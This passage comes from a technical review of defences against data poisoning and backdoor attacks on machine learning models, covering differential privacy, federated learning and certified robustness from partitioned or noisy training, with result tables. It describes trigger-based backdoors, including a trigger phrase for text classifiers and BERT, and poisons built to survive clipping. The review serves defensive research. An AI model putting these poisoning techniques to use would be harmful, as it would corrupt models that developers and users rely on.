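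Clipping failed against a stronger attack designed by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues. The loss was 17.8 percent without clipping and 21.7 percent with a clipping limit of 2. Of the 4,320 poisoned examples, 3,970 were copies of a single coat picture. Clipping limits the influence of each copy separately, but it doesn't stop the effects of thousands of identical copies from adding up. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a developer who removes duplicates would probably catch it.

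Other attackers want a model to misclassify one particular input. In these tests, the poisoned examples had correct labels and looked normal to a person, and the developer added them while retraining an already trained model. With ordinary retraining, a single poisoned example succeeded against 47 percent of targets on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, and 50 percent on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the results with DP-SGD, with lost accuracy given as a share of the ordinary model's accuracy.

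| Data and model | Attack success, clipping only | Accuracy lost | Attack success, clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 9.3% | under 10% | 9.0% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small neural network | 1.3% | 4% | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21% | 48% | 21% | 15% |

Clipping accounts for almost all of the protection in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the attack was about as successful with added noise as without it, but the loss of accuracy was smaller. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so the smaller loss may be due more to the tuning than to the noise.

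When the attacker could use several poisons, however, the attack on Purchase-100 succeeded more than 94 percent of the time at every clipping limit. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Each batch could now contain more than one poison, and their clipped gradients added up.

Strong noise stopped nearly all of these attacks, but it also made the models much less accurate. The attack success rate fell to 7 percent for the logistic regression, which lost 75 percent of its accuracy, and to zero for a neural network, which lost 61 percent. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients of clean examples shrink as the model learns them. Late in training, the noise can therefore outweigh the gradients the model still needs to learn from.

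Hong and colleagues also tested the case where a developer can use private training for only part of the process. When they trained a model privately and then retrained it in the ordinary way, a single poison succeeded 17 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. Attacks with several poisons still always worked, but needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

### Backdoors in digits and text

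Clipping looked much stronger in an earlier test, which Du, Jia and Song (2019) reported in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some images of handwritten digits and labelled each image as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled as a 4. They then trained a small convolutional network with a clipping limit of 1.

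| Share of images poisoned | Ordinary training: accuracy / attack success | Clipping only | Clipping and a little noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.9% / 47.9% | 97.7% / 0.2% | 97.6% / 0.3% |
| 1% | 99.0% / 97.1% | 97.8% / 0.4% | 97.7% / 0.3% |
| 5% | 99.1% / 98.1% | 97.5% / 0.3% | 97.3% / 0.4% |

Clipping alone almost eliminated the backdoor, even with 3,000 poisoned images among 60,000. Accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, but when the original error rate is about 1 percent, losing even one point roughly doubles the number of mistakes. The backdoor may have been unusually easy to block because it required a different wrong answer for each digit, so the poisoned images did not all push the network in the same direction.

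*Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested private training against poisoning on three language tasks: judging whether IMDb film reviews are positive, sorting TREC questions by the kind of answer they need, and sorting DBPedia encyclopedia entries by topic. The attacker put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of less than 0.5 percent of the training texts and gave those texts a wrong label. Adding the phrase to a new text was then meant to make the classifier label a negative review as positive, or an entry about a company as one about a school.

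Their measure of attack success subtracts the share of the same texts that the model misclassifies without the trigger. This matters because private training causes mistakes of its own. If a model confuses companies with schools even without the trigger, those errors don't count toward the attack's success.

Xu and colleagues attacked three kinds of model on each task, from a simple average of word representations to BERT. In six of the nine cases, they found settings that brought attack success below 5 percent and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. The best result came from a convolutional network on DBPedia, where clipping alone cut attack success from 94.9 to 0.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percent. The defence also weakened attacks in which the attacker used knowledge of a trained model to choose triggers. Training with the defence took about 2.2 times as long.

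BERT was harder to protect, and clipping and noise worked better together than apart.

| Task (BERT) | Clipping only: accuracy / attack success | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.4% / 50.1% | 87.5% / 90.8% | 86.8% / 33.9% |
| DBPedia | 99.1% / 99.4% | 99.1% / 99.2% | 99.2% / 44.5% |
| TREC | 92.8% / 95.1% | 87.2% / 80.2% | 87.4% / 30.8% |

On DBPedia, neither clipping nor noise helped on its own, but together they more than halved attack success with no loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence from these classifiers that noise contributes something. However, each row covers only one clipping limit, and a stricter limit might have worked without noise, as it did for the convolutional network. The backdoor also still worked on 31 to 45 percent of texts. The noise multipliers on IMDb and DBPedia were 0.005, compared with around 1 or more in typical private training, which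 is too low for a useful privacy guarantee.

### Finding poison by its loss

Du and colleagues mainly wanted to detect poisoned examples. A private model learns common patterns well but hardly learns rare ones, so its loss should stay high on poisoned examples. A developer can then inspect or remove the training examples with the highest loss.

A ranking scores 100 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. When 1 percent of the data is poisoned, a random order scores about 1. In the digit experiment with 1 percent poison, ranking by an ordinary model's loss scored 27, because the model had learned the backdoor and its loss on the poisoned images was no longer high. Clipping raised the score to 92, and a little noise raised it to 95. With 5 percent poison, the ordinary model scored 15 and the clipped one 95.

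Noise made a larger difference in a related test. Du and colleagues mixed pictures of letters into pictures of digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. When letters made up 10 percent of the data, ordinary training scored 72, clipping scored 78, and clipping with strong noise scored 97. When letters made up only 0.1 percent, ordinary training scored 99.9, and the same strong noise lowered the score to 90.

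They also proved a lower limit on the difference between a private model's loss on outliers and on normal data, assuming that private training approaches the best possible model as data increase. The limit weakens as the number of outliers grows, unless epsilon shrinks to compensate. It also weakens if the noise is so strong that the model learns normal data badly. The best amount of noise therefore depends on the amount of poison, which a developer usually does not know.

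The method also worked when Du and colleagues trained a network to spot faults in real logs from a large file system. The test set had 16,838 abnormal sessions. The best earlier system had missed 619 of them and raised 833 false alarms. With private training, the network missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms at one setting, and missed 123 and raised 1,040 at another. Each pass through the data could take up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training.

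Detection could let a developer avoid the drop in accuracy that private training causes, since the final model can be trained normally on the cleaned data. However, that model has no privacy guarantee, and any poison that escapes the filter has its full effect. Rare but correct examples also keep a high loss under private training, so a filter that removed all the examples with the highest loss would discard them along with the poison.

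### Teachers, votes and noisy labels

By 2023, published results were mixed, and nearly all concerned DP-SGD. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared it with other private methods on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They put a small patch on half the training images of one class (about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10) and labelled them as another class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and every time on MNIST.

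One alternative was PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It works in four steps:

1. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Every teacher votes on the class of each image in a public, unlabelled set.
3. The program adds random noise to the vote counts and takes the class with the most votes as the label.
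4. A new model, the student, trains on the public images with these labels, and only the student goes into use.

One changed private image can affect only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides a change that small. The version of PATE in these tests also discards an image if its leading class gets too few votes. Suppose there are 200 teachers and the threshold is 150 votes. If 180 teachers label an ordinary image a cat, the student trains on it. If 110 label a patched image a dog and 90 label it a cat, PATE discards it.

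The other alternative was label differential privacy, or Label-DP. Here the two neighbouring datasets differ only in the label of one example, so the training procedure needs to hide labels but not images. A backdoor of this kind depends on wrong labels, which is why Razmi and colleagues expected Label-DP to weaken it with less noise. They tested two versions:

- LP-2ST trains a first model on part of the data with randomized labels. It then randomizes the remaining labels, choosing only among the first model's leading guesses for each image. A wrong label that is not among those guesses disappears.
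- ALIBI adds noise to every label, then uses the model's own predictions during training to estimate what the original label was.

Label-DP gives no guarantee against poisons with correct labels, such as those in the single-target attacks on Purchase-100 and CIFAR-10.

More noise in DP-SGD generally lowered both attack success and accuracy. The effect of the clipping limit depended on the optimizer and the learning rate, and in one setup it did not steadily increase or decrease as the limit changed. Razmi and colleagues conclude that differences in such settings explain much of the disagreement between earlier papers. This variation also makes it hard for a developer who does not know what the attack looks like to choose the right limit.

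PATE gave the best results of all when they removed its noise, and with it the privacy guarantee. The threshold did most of the work. With 200 teachers, each one trained on only about 200 images, perhaps ten of them patched. Some teachers learned the backdoor and others did not, so patched images often failed to reach the threshold. (Other researchers have turned this kind of voting into a defence with proofs.)

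The methods did better against smaller attacks. Razmi and colleagues patched 10 percent of one CIFAR-10 class, about 500 images. For each method, they looked for the largest epsilon that kept attack success at or below 1 percent. An ordinary model was 91.2 percent accurate.

| Method | Accuracy | Epsilon | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.0% | no guarantee | 220 seconds |
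| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 (labels only) | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 seconds |

Private training stopped 500 poisons while lowering the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by just two or three percentage points, but it only had to adjust the final layers of a network already trained on a large set of other photographs. Training a whole network privately usually lowers accuracy much more.

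### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their data to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.

An attacker who controls a device can skip poisoning the data and return any update, including one scaled up to outweigh all the others. Clipping updates limits the influence of a whole device rather than a single example. In the experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), clipping and noise at the level of participants could stop a backdoor, but only at settings that also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The attack remained effective when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in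 a single round.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and selected thirty people per training round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, while honest participants could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting update length to 3 left nearly all honest updates unchanged and stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the attack further.

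The attack worked well with one attacker in every round, which corresponds to about 3.3 percent of all users, or more than 100 people. It became less effective when attackers made up less than 1 percent of users.

Sun and colleagues added too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) tested whether adding enough noise for such a guarantee would work better against backdoors. In central privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their average, which protects everything from one participant as a unit. In local privacy, each participant runs DP-SGD on its own device, which protects individual records. Naseri and colleagues repeated the earlier setup with 2,400 participants and one attacker in every round, using a backdoor that depended on a single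 pixel.

| Defence | Accuracy on main task | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Update limit of 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Update limit of 5 and a little noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Update limit of 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 62% or 69% | 10% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |

(Naseri and colleagues give both figures for the accuracy of local privacy.)

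They conclude that local and central privacy defend better than the earlier methods. On these digits, that is true only compared with the looser limit of 5. A limit of 3 stopped nearly as many attacks as central privacy and kept accuracy about 12 percentage points higher. But central privacy also made it harder to find out whose data had gone into the model.

Noise helped more on CIFAR-10. An update limit alone reduced backdoor success from 90 to 26 percent, adding a little noise brought it to 14 percent, and central privacy with ε = 2.8 brought it to 8 percent. But central privacy also lowered accuracy to 78 percent, from 84 percent under attack without a defence. When the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, central privacy cut backdoor success from 95 to 15 percent, but accuracy fell from about 80 to 55 percent, barely better than random guessing.

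Local privacy has its own weakness because it relies on participants to add the noise. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip this step, so that only the honest updates were noisy, the backdoor was more successful than it had been without any defence.

### Poisons that survive clipping

Most of these experiments used attacks that their designers had not adapted to private training. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea tested adapted attacks for their audits, which use planted examples to find a lower bound on epsilon.

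Ordinary backdoors were poor tests of privacy. Training with clipping but no noise has no finite epsilon, yet testing it with an ordinary backdoor on Fashion-MNIST gave a lower bound of only 0.11. Someone who relied on this test might have concluded that clipping alone made the model almost perfectly private.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea then designed poisons whose influence survives clipping. These poisons gave bounds almost four times as high on average for the same pictures. The next table shows their results for a small neural network that told T-shirts from trousers, with a clipping limit of 1 and at most eight poisons among 6,000 pictures. A higher measured epsilon means that the poisons left a clearer trace.

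| Epsilon guaranteed by the proof | Measured epsilon, fixed starting parameters | Measured epsilon, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No noise, so no guarantee | 4.54 | 0.42 |

The measured epsilon of 4.54 is the highest that 500 training runs could produce, and it means that the auditor identified the poisoned models every time. So clipping alone did not hide a handful of well-designed poisons when training always started from the same parameters. Adding noise did hide them, at least partly. Random starting parameters also helped, although the standard proofs do not take them into account. With random starts, the clipping limit mattered more than the noise. Without any noise, lowering the limit from 2 to 0.5 reduced the measured epsilon from 0.79 to 0.10.

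These measurements show whether poison leaves a detectable trace, which is easier to achieve than a usable backdoor. They are still a reason to distrust very low attack success rates from experiments with ordinary backdoors, because a defence that stops an attack designed for undefended models may fail against an attacker who knows about the clipping.

### Guarantee, clipping or less learning

The formal guarantee cannot explain most of the protection. The models that Du and colleagues trained with clipping alone had no guarantee, yet they resisted up to 3,000 poisoned examples. Razmi and colleagues had a guarantee for DP-SGD, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but at those values group privacy gives no limit beyond about six examples, and they planted about 500. Noise can still hinder an attack beyond that limit, but the evidence for this is purely experimental. Research on stronger proofs continues,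 for example in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

Clipping provided nearly all the protection against the backdoored digits, the flipped labels and the single-poison attacks, and a well-chosen limit on updates did the same in federated learning. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how machine learning defences affect one another, likewise attributes the robustness of DP-SGD to the choice of clipping and noise settings.

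But clipping helps only within a range of limits. Oprea and Jagielski ran their five-copy test on handwritten digits with four clipping limits and no noise. A vulnerability of 1 again means that the poisoning harms the target as much as it would without a defence.

| Clipping limit | Accuracy (95.7% without clipping) | Median vulnerability | Cases where clipping helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
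| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | not reported |

The strictest limits made things worse because the model no longer learned enough to classify the targets correctly. Oprea and Jagielski also measured what they call friendly fire, the chance that a defence noticeably raises a model's loss on an example. For the typical digit, this chance was zero at three of the four clipping limits and 3 percent at the loosest one. With a private method that adds noise to the loss function instead, it was between 19 and 37 percent, even though they counted only larger increases in loss for that method.

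They acknowledge results that do not fit their view that clipping is responsible for the protection. Noise helped in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, and more private models were better at detecting poison in those of Du and colleagues. They suggest that noise may affect neural networks during training in ways that it does not affect simpler models. The BERT results and the audits also came from neural networks, and in both, noise added to the effect of clipping.

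The remaining explanation is that private models resist poison because they learn less. Attack success and accuracy both fell when Hong and colleagues used strong noise against several poisons, and in the federated test with tweets. This explanation fits the text classifiers less well, because clipping or noise raised BERT's accuracy on DBPedia from 95.6 percent with ordinary training to as much as 99.2 percent.

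Overall accuracy is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, though. A model could miss every rare pattern in its data, including backdoors and useful patterns, while its accuracy on a typical test set hardly changed. To tell whether private training suppresses backdoors more than other rare patterns, researchers would also have to test how well the same model learns harmless patterns that are just as rare.

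None of these experiments compares a private model with an ordinary one deliberately trained to the same accuracy. In the audits, every model in that table had a training accuracy between 96 and 98 percent, but all of them used clipping. In the digit experiments of Du and colleagues, the ordinary models were between one and two percentage points more accurate than the clipped ones. The difference was only 0.4 points at the loosest clipping limit that Oprea and Jagielski tried, but their clipped models were trained without noise, and that limit helped in only half of the cases. To make the comparison, one could stop ordinary training when its accuracy matches that of the private model, then attack both models. This would take little compute with models this small. Xu and colleagues mention that other researchers had already proposed stopping training early to keep text classifiers from learning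 a backdoor.

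## Certificates from split training sets and from noisy training

A certificate is a proof that a single prediction would stay the same under every change to the training data up to a stated size. The 2019 theorem on expected cost limits only an average over training runs, so it does not guarantee that the prediction for a particular input would stay the same.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified for a given number of changes. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have certificates for at least ten changes, its certified accuracy at ten changes is 60 percent. This figure is calculated as if an attacker could choose a different set of ten changes for each image. An attacker who has to use one set for all the images may do less damage.

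A classifier that always gives the same answer, whatever its training data, is immune to all poisoning. If the classes are equally common, it is right 10 percent of the time with ten classes and 50 percent with two. A defense with a certified accuracy below those levels therefore guarantees less than this classifier does.

### Splitting the data and voting

The simplest certificates come from partition aggregation. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a version that works with any kind of model:

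1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by N decides which of N parts the example joins.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. All N models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. If they had assigned images to parts in turn, one extra image near the start could have moved every later image into a different part. The same part must also always produce the same model, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

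As a result, an inserted or deleted example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. (PATE relies on the same fact.)

Suppose 100 models vote on a picture. Cat gets 70 votes, dog gets 20, and other animals share the remaining ten. The most an attacker can do with one change is turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which cuts cat's lead by two. After 24 changes, the count is at worst 46 to 44, and cat still wins. After 25 it could be 45 to 45, and after 26 dog could win. The certificate is therefore 25 if cat comes before dog in the list and 24 if it comes after. In general, the certificate is

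⌊(n₁ − max(n_c + t_c)) / 2⌋,

where n₁ is the winner's vote count, n_c is the count for another class c, and the maximum runs over all the other classes. The term t_c is 1 if class c would win a tie against the winner and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

A replacement can affect two parts, so the certificate in this example covers 12 replacements.

The theorem holds for any starting dataset, so the developer can use the formula even if the data is already poisoned. Suppose the 70 to 20 vote came from models whose training data contained 24 poisoned insertions. Without those insertions, the ensemble would still have answered "cat".

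The same reasoning applies to backdoors, but *Deep Partition Aggregation* protects against them only if, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) puts it, the attacker would fail "without poisoning any training data". If models trained on clean data classify a cat with a yellow square as a cat by 70 votes to 20, then 24 poisoned photographs cannot make the ensemble classify it as a dog. But if the square hides so much of the cat that the clean models already classify it as a dog, the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

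### Smaller parts and weaker models

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires splitting the training set into many parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The last column of the table shows the number of insertions or deletions at which Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy is 50 percent.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes |
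|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

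Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model trained on 20 images is right about half the time, and voting cancels out most of the errors. The 509 changes are 0.85 percent of the digit training set. On the photographs, the best result is nine changes out of 50,000 images, or 0.018 percent. Splitting the photographs into 250 parts instead of 50 made the typical certificate smaller, because the weaker models disagreed more and the winning margins shrank.

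Training takes less computation than one might expect from the number of models, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. The greater burden comes after training, when the developer has to store all the models and run each one on every input.

Accuracy holds up much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn visual features from the full set of images, and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy stayed at or above 50 percent for up to 392 changed labels. But the developer has to trust the images, and developers cannot trust text from the web in the same way.

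The later *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by cutting the data into finer parts and giving each part to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of M examples can tolerate only about M/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain. The conjecture also implies that an input that takes thousands of examples to learn will always be easier to poison than one that takes twenty.

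### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Bagging is an older technique that trains several models, each on a random sample of the data, and takes a majority vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging also yields certificates, because most small samples contain no poisoned examples.

Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random sample votes for the winning class, and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. Each sample consists of k draws from n examples, and the same example can come up more than once. Apart from tiny rounding terms, an attacker who alters r examples cannot change the result if

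1 − (1 − r/n)^k < (p₁ − p₂)/2.

The left side is the probability that a sample contains at least one altered example. With 60,000 images, samples of 100, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the right side is 0.25. The condition then holds for up to 172 altered images.

Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the developer estimates p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of models. Unlike a certificate from fixed parts, the resulting certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Using 1,000 models trained on 100 digits each, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1 percent on MNIST with 100 poisoned examples. They report that with the same number of poisoned examples, the method of Ma and colleagues had a certified accuracy of zero on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. They also proved that no larger certificate is possible from the same probabilities without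 assumptions about how the models learn.

### Certificates from DP-SGD

Partition aggregation and bagging keep poisoned examples out of most models' training data. DP-SGD instead trains every model on the whole dataset and adds noise during training to hide the influence of a few examples. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues use that noise to derive robustness certificates for single predictions.

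Certificates from noisy training are based on treating training as a random mechanism. If a developer ran DP-SGD many times on the same data, perhaps 70 percent of the resulting models would classify a picture as a cat and 20 percent as a dog. The final prediction is the most probable class. Certifying it requires a bound on how much changing R training examples could shift those probabilities.

A single pair of epsilon and delta gives a rough limit. A privacy profile is more precise, because it gives the smallest delta that works for every possible epsilon. Write δ_R(ε) for the profile when R examples change. If an outcome has probability p on the original data and p′ on the changed data, the definition of differential privacy says that p ≤ e^ε · p′ + δ_R(ε), and therefore

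p′ ≥ e^(−ε) · (p − δ_R(ε)).

This holds for every epsilon, so one can choose the epsilon that gives the highest lower limit. Applying it to "the model says cat" shows how improbable cat could become. Applying it to "the model does not say dog" shows how probable dog could become. The prediction is safe if cat's lowest possible probability is still above dog's highest:

max_ε e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ_R(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ_R(ε)) > 1.

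Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's probability, and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Negative values of epsilon are also allowed. The attacker could make R changes, each an addition or a removal. This gives R + 1 cases, and the condition must hold in each. Checking the cases separately gives larger certificates than using one profile loose enough to cover them all.

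Saxena and colleagues retrained an image network that had been pretrained on a large public collection of photographs. They used a noise scale of σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images. They observe that at these settings each training step behaves almost like one that uses the whole dataset and adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, where γ is the probability that a given image is in the batch.

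This makes it possible to estimate a certificate by hand. For CIFAR-10, γ is 0.00256, so the noise at each step is about 1,170 times the most one image can contribute. Over eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps, one image's total effect can reach about 0.048 standard deviations, and the effect grows in proportion to the number of changed images. A 70 to 20 split can survive a shift of up to 0.68 standard deviations, so the certificate covers 14 changed images. The same training also satisfies the single pair ε = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but applying the group privacy rule to that pair gives a certificate for only four changed images.

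An epsilon of 0.15 is much stricter than the values used in most of the experiments on small classifiers, but the certificates are still small. Even if 99.9 percent of training runs agreed on an answer, the estimated certificate would cover only about 64 of the 50,000 images. Longer training makes the certificates even smaller.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the privacy profile led to higher certified accuracy than a corrected version of an older way of calculating DP-SGD's guarantee. When r examples change, the clipped sum can move by up to r clipping lengths, but Shijie Liu and colleagues assumed a maximum of one in their 2023 group privacy analysis. Correcting this means dividing the noise scale by r. With ten changed examples and σ = 3, the calculation should use a noise scale of 0.3, so the original analysis overstated the guarantee.

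The certificate applies to the majority answer over many training runs, and the developer has to do enough runs to estimate the probabilities. A developer who trains and releases only one private model gets no certificate for its predictions.

### Triggers in the test input

Saxena and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the test image to cover backdoors, whose triggers appear in the test input. The noise makes slightly different versions of an image hard to tell apart, so this step has its own privacy profile. A computer can combine this profile with the one for training, and the certification condition stays the same.

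Changes to the training data and to the image now count against the same margin. If the attacker changes ten training images in the earlier example with the 70 to 20 split, that uses a shift of 0.48 standard deviations out of the permitted 0.68. Independent Gaussian shifts combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so 0.49 standard deviations remain for the trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise on the test image has a standard deviation of 0.25, the trigger can have a length of up to 0.12. A trigger of that length could change a single pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white.

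Real triggers are often much more visible. The four inverted pixels that Du and colleagues used change the image of a digit by a Euclidean distance of about 2. To certify against that trigger together with ten changed training images, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4, which would obscure the digit.

Partition aggregation fits into the same framework if one imagines picking one of its N models at random. Changing R examples alters at most R parts, counting a replacement as two changes. The chance of picking an altered model is therefore at most R/N, and this is the value of the privacy profile at every epsilon from zero upwards. Putting it into the certification condition gives

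p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N.

With 100 models and a 70 to 20 vote, R must be below 25. Counting votes by hand gives the same result, except that it also uses the tie rule. If the developer also adds noise with profile δ_b(ε) to the test input, the combined profile is R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

Unlike partition aggregation alone, the combined certificate also covers triggers that would fool a model trained on clean data. But it covers only triggers up to a limited size, and each model has to classify many noisy copies of every input.

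### Noise on the training examples

Bagging counts an altered image as fully corrupted, even if the attacker changed it only slightly. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise that can hide small alterations. Their procedure draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to every image in it, sometimes replaces a label with a random one, and adds noise to the test image. They assume the attacker can alter existing examples but not add or remove any.

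An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Hockey-stick divergences, a family of f-divergences, contain the same information as a privacy profile. Rose and Oprea calculate a separate limit for samples that contain no altered images, one altered image, two, and so on, then average these limits, weighting each by how likely that kind of sample is. A new kind of noise requires only a new limit for that noise, not a new proof for the whole procedure.

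Sampling greatly reduces the number of altered images that the noise has to mask. If an attacker alters 2 percent of the roughly 13,000 images of 1s and 7s in MNIST, noise alone has to mask about 260 altered images, and the Euclidean length of their combined change can be 16 times that of the change to one image. A sample of 50 images would contain only one altered image on average.

In the tests on these digits, the attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by a length of up to 1. Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45 percent with 2 percent of the images poisoned, while the certified accuracy of an earlier method that used noise without sampling fell to zero beyond 0.5 percent. But there are only two classes, so a program that always answered "1" would have a higher certified accuracy than 45 percent. The experiments also needed 10,000 models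 for the digits and 1,000 for the photographs.

Noise on images helped only against very small changes. On the full set of digits, certificates were much larger than those from bagging when the attacker could change each image by a length of 1, but hardly larger at a length of 2. Noise on labels helped only in tasks with two classes. According to Rose and Oprea, this is because an image stays recognizable when many of its pixels are slightly wrong, whereas a wrong label gives the model nothing correct to learn from that example.

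An attacker who writes a new web page is not limited to small changes. Adding noise to training examples doesn't help certify a model against this kind of poisoning and lowers its accuracy, so the certificate has to come from sampling.

### Bounding training without randomness

A developer can also certify the single model it actually trains. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each parameter, containing every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted change to the data. A prediction has a certificate if its class's lowest possible score within those ranges is higher than every other class's highest possible score.

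In the simplest version, the program updates the ranges alongside the model. At each step, it uses the current ranges to work out the lowest and highest gradient each example could have. To allow for n arbitrary replacements when bounding a parameter's movement in one direction, it leaves out the n examples that would push the parameter least in that direction and adds the largest push that n new examples could give. Clipping is needed because the push from a new example would otherwise have no limit. The method clips each number in a gradient separately instead of shrinking the whole gradient.

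Suppose a batch contains 1,000 examples, the attacker can replace ten of them, and clipping keeps every number in an example's gradient between −0.1 and 0.1. In the first step, the replacements can change the average gradient for one parameter by at most 0.002, which moves the parameter by at most 0.0002 at a learning rate of 0.1. The next step starts from uncertain parameters, so the gradients of the clean examples are uncertain too, and the ranges of possible parameter values keep growing.

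The ranges also grow faster than they should, because the simple calculation lets the attacker choose a different set of ten examples for each parameter. Sosnin and colleagues measured this effect on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The simple calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while an exact optimization took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15. The exact method quickly becomes impractical for larger models. The simple one works best with large batches and few passes through the data.

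On MNIST with flipped labels, the simple method produced certificates in seconds. Sosnin and colleagues report that partition aggregation with 3,000 models takes about 20 hours, but it gave stronger guarantees in every case they compared.

The results were better when only a small part of the model was open to attack. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues took a network that already recognized some eye diseases from retinal scans and retrained only its last layer to recognize another. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The attacker had to mislabel at least 600 of these before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before retraining. Backdoors were harder to rule out. Even with no poisoned training data, changing each pixel of a test scan by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50 percent.

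These certificates assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and the training settings stay fixed. They also cover only the data used with this method, so they do not protect against poison in the data that trained the earlier layers. The same limit applies to the image networks that Saxena and colleagues retrained.

### From classes to text

All of these certificates suit a classifier, which gives one answer from a short list. A language model instead produces text one token at a time, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that changing one token alters the probabilities of all later ones.

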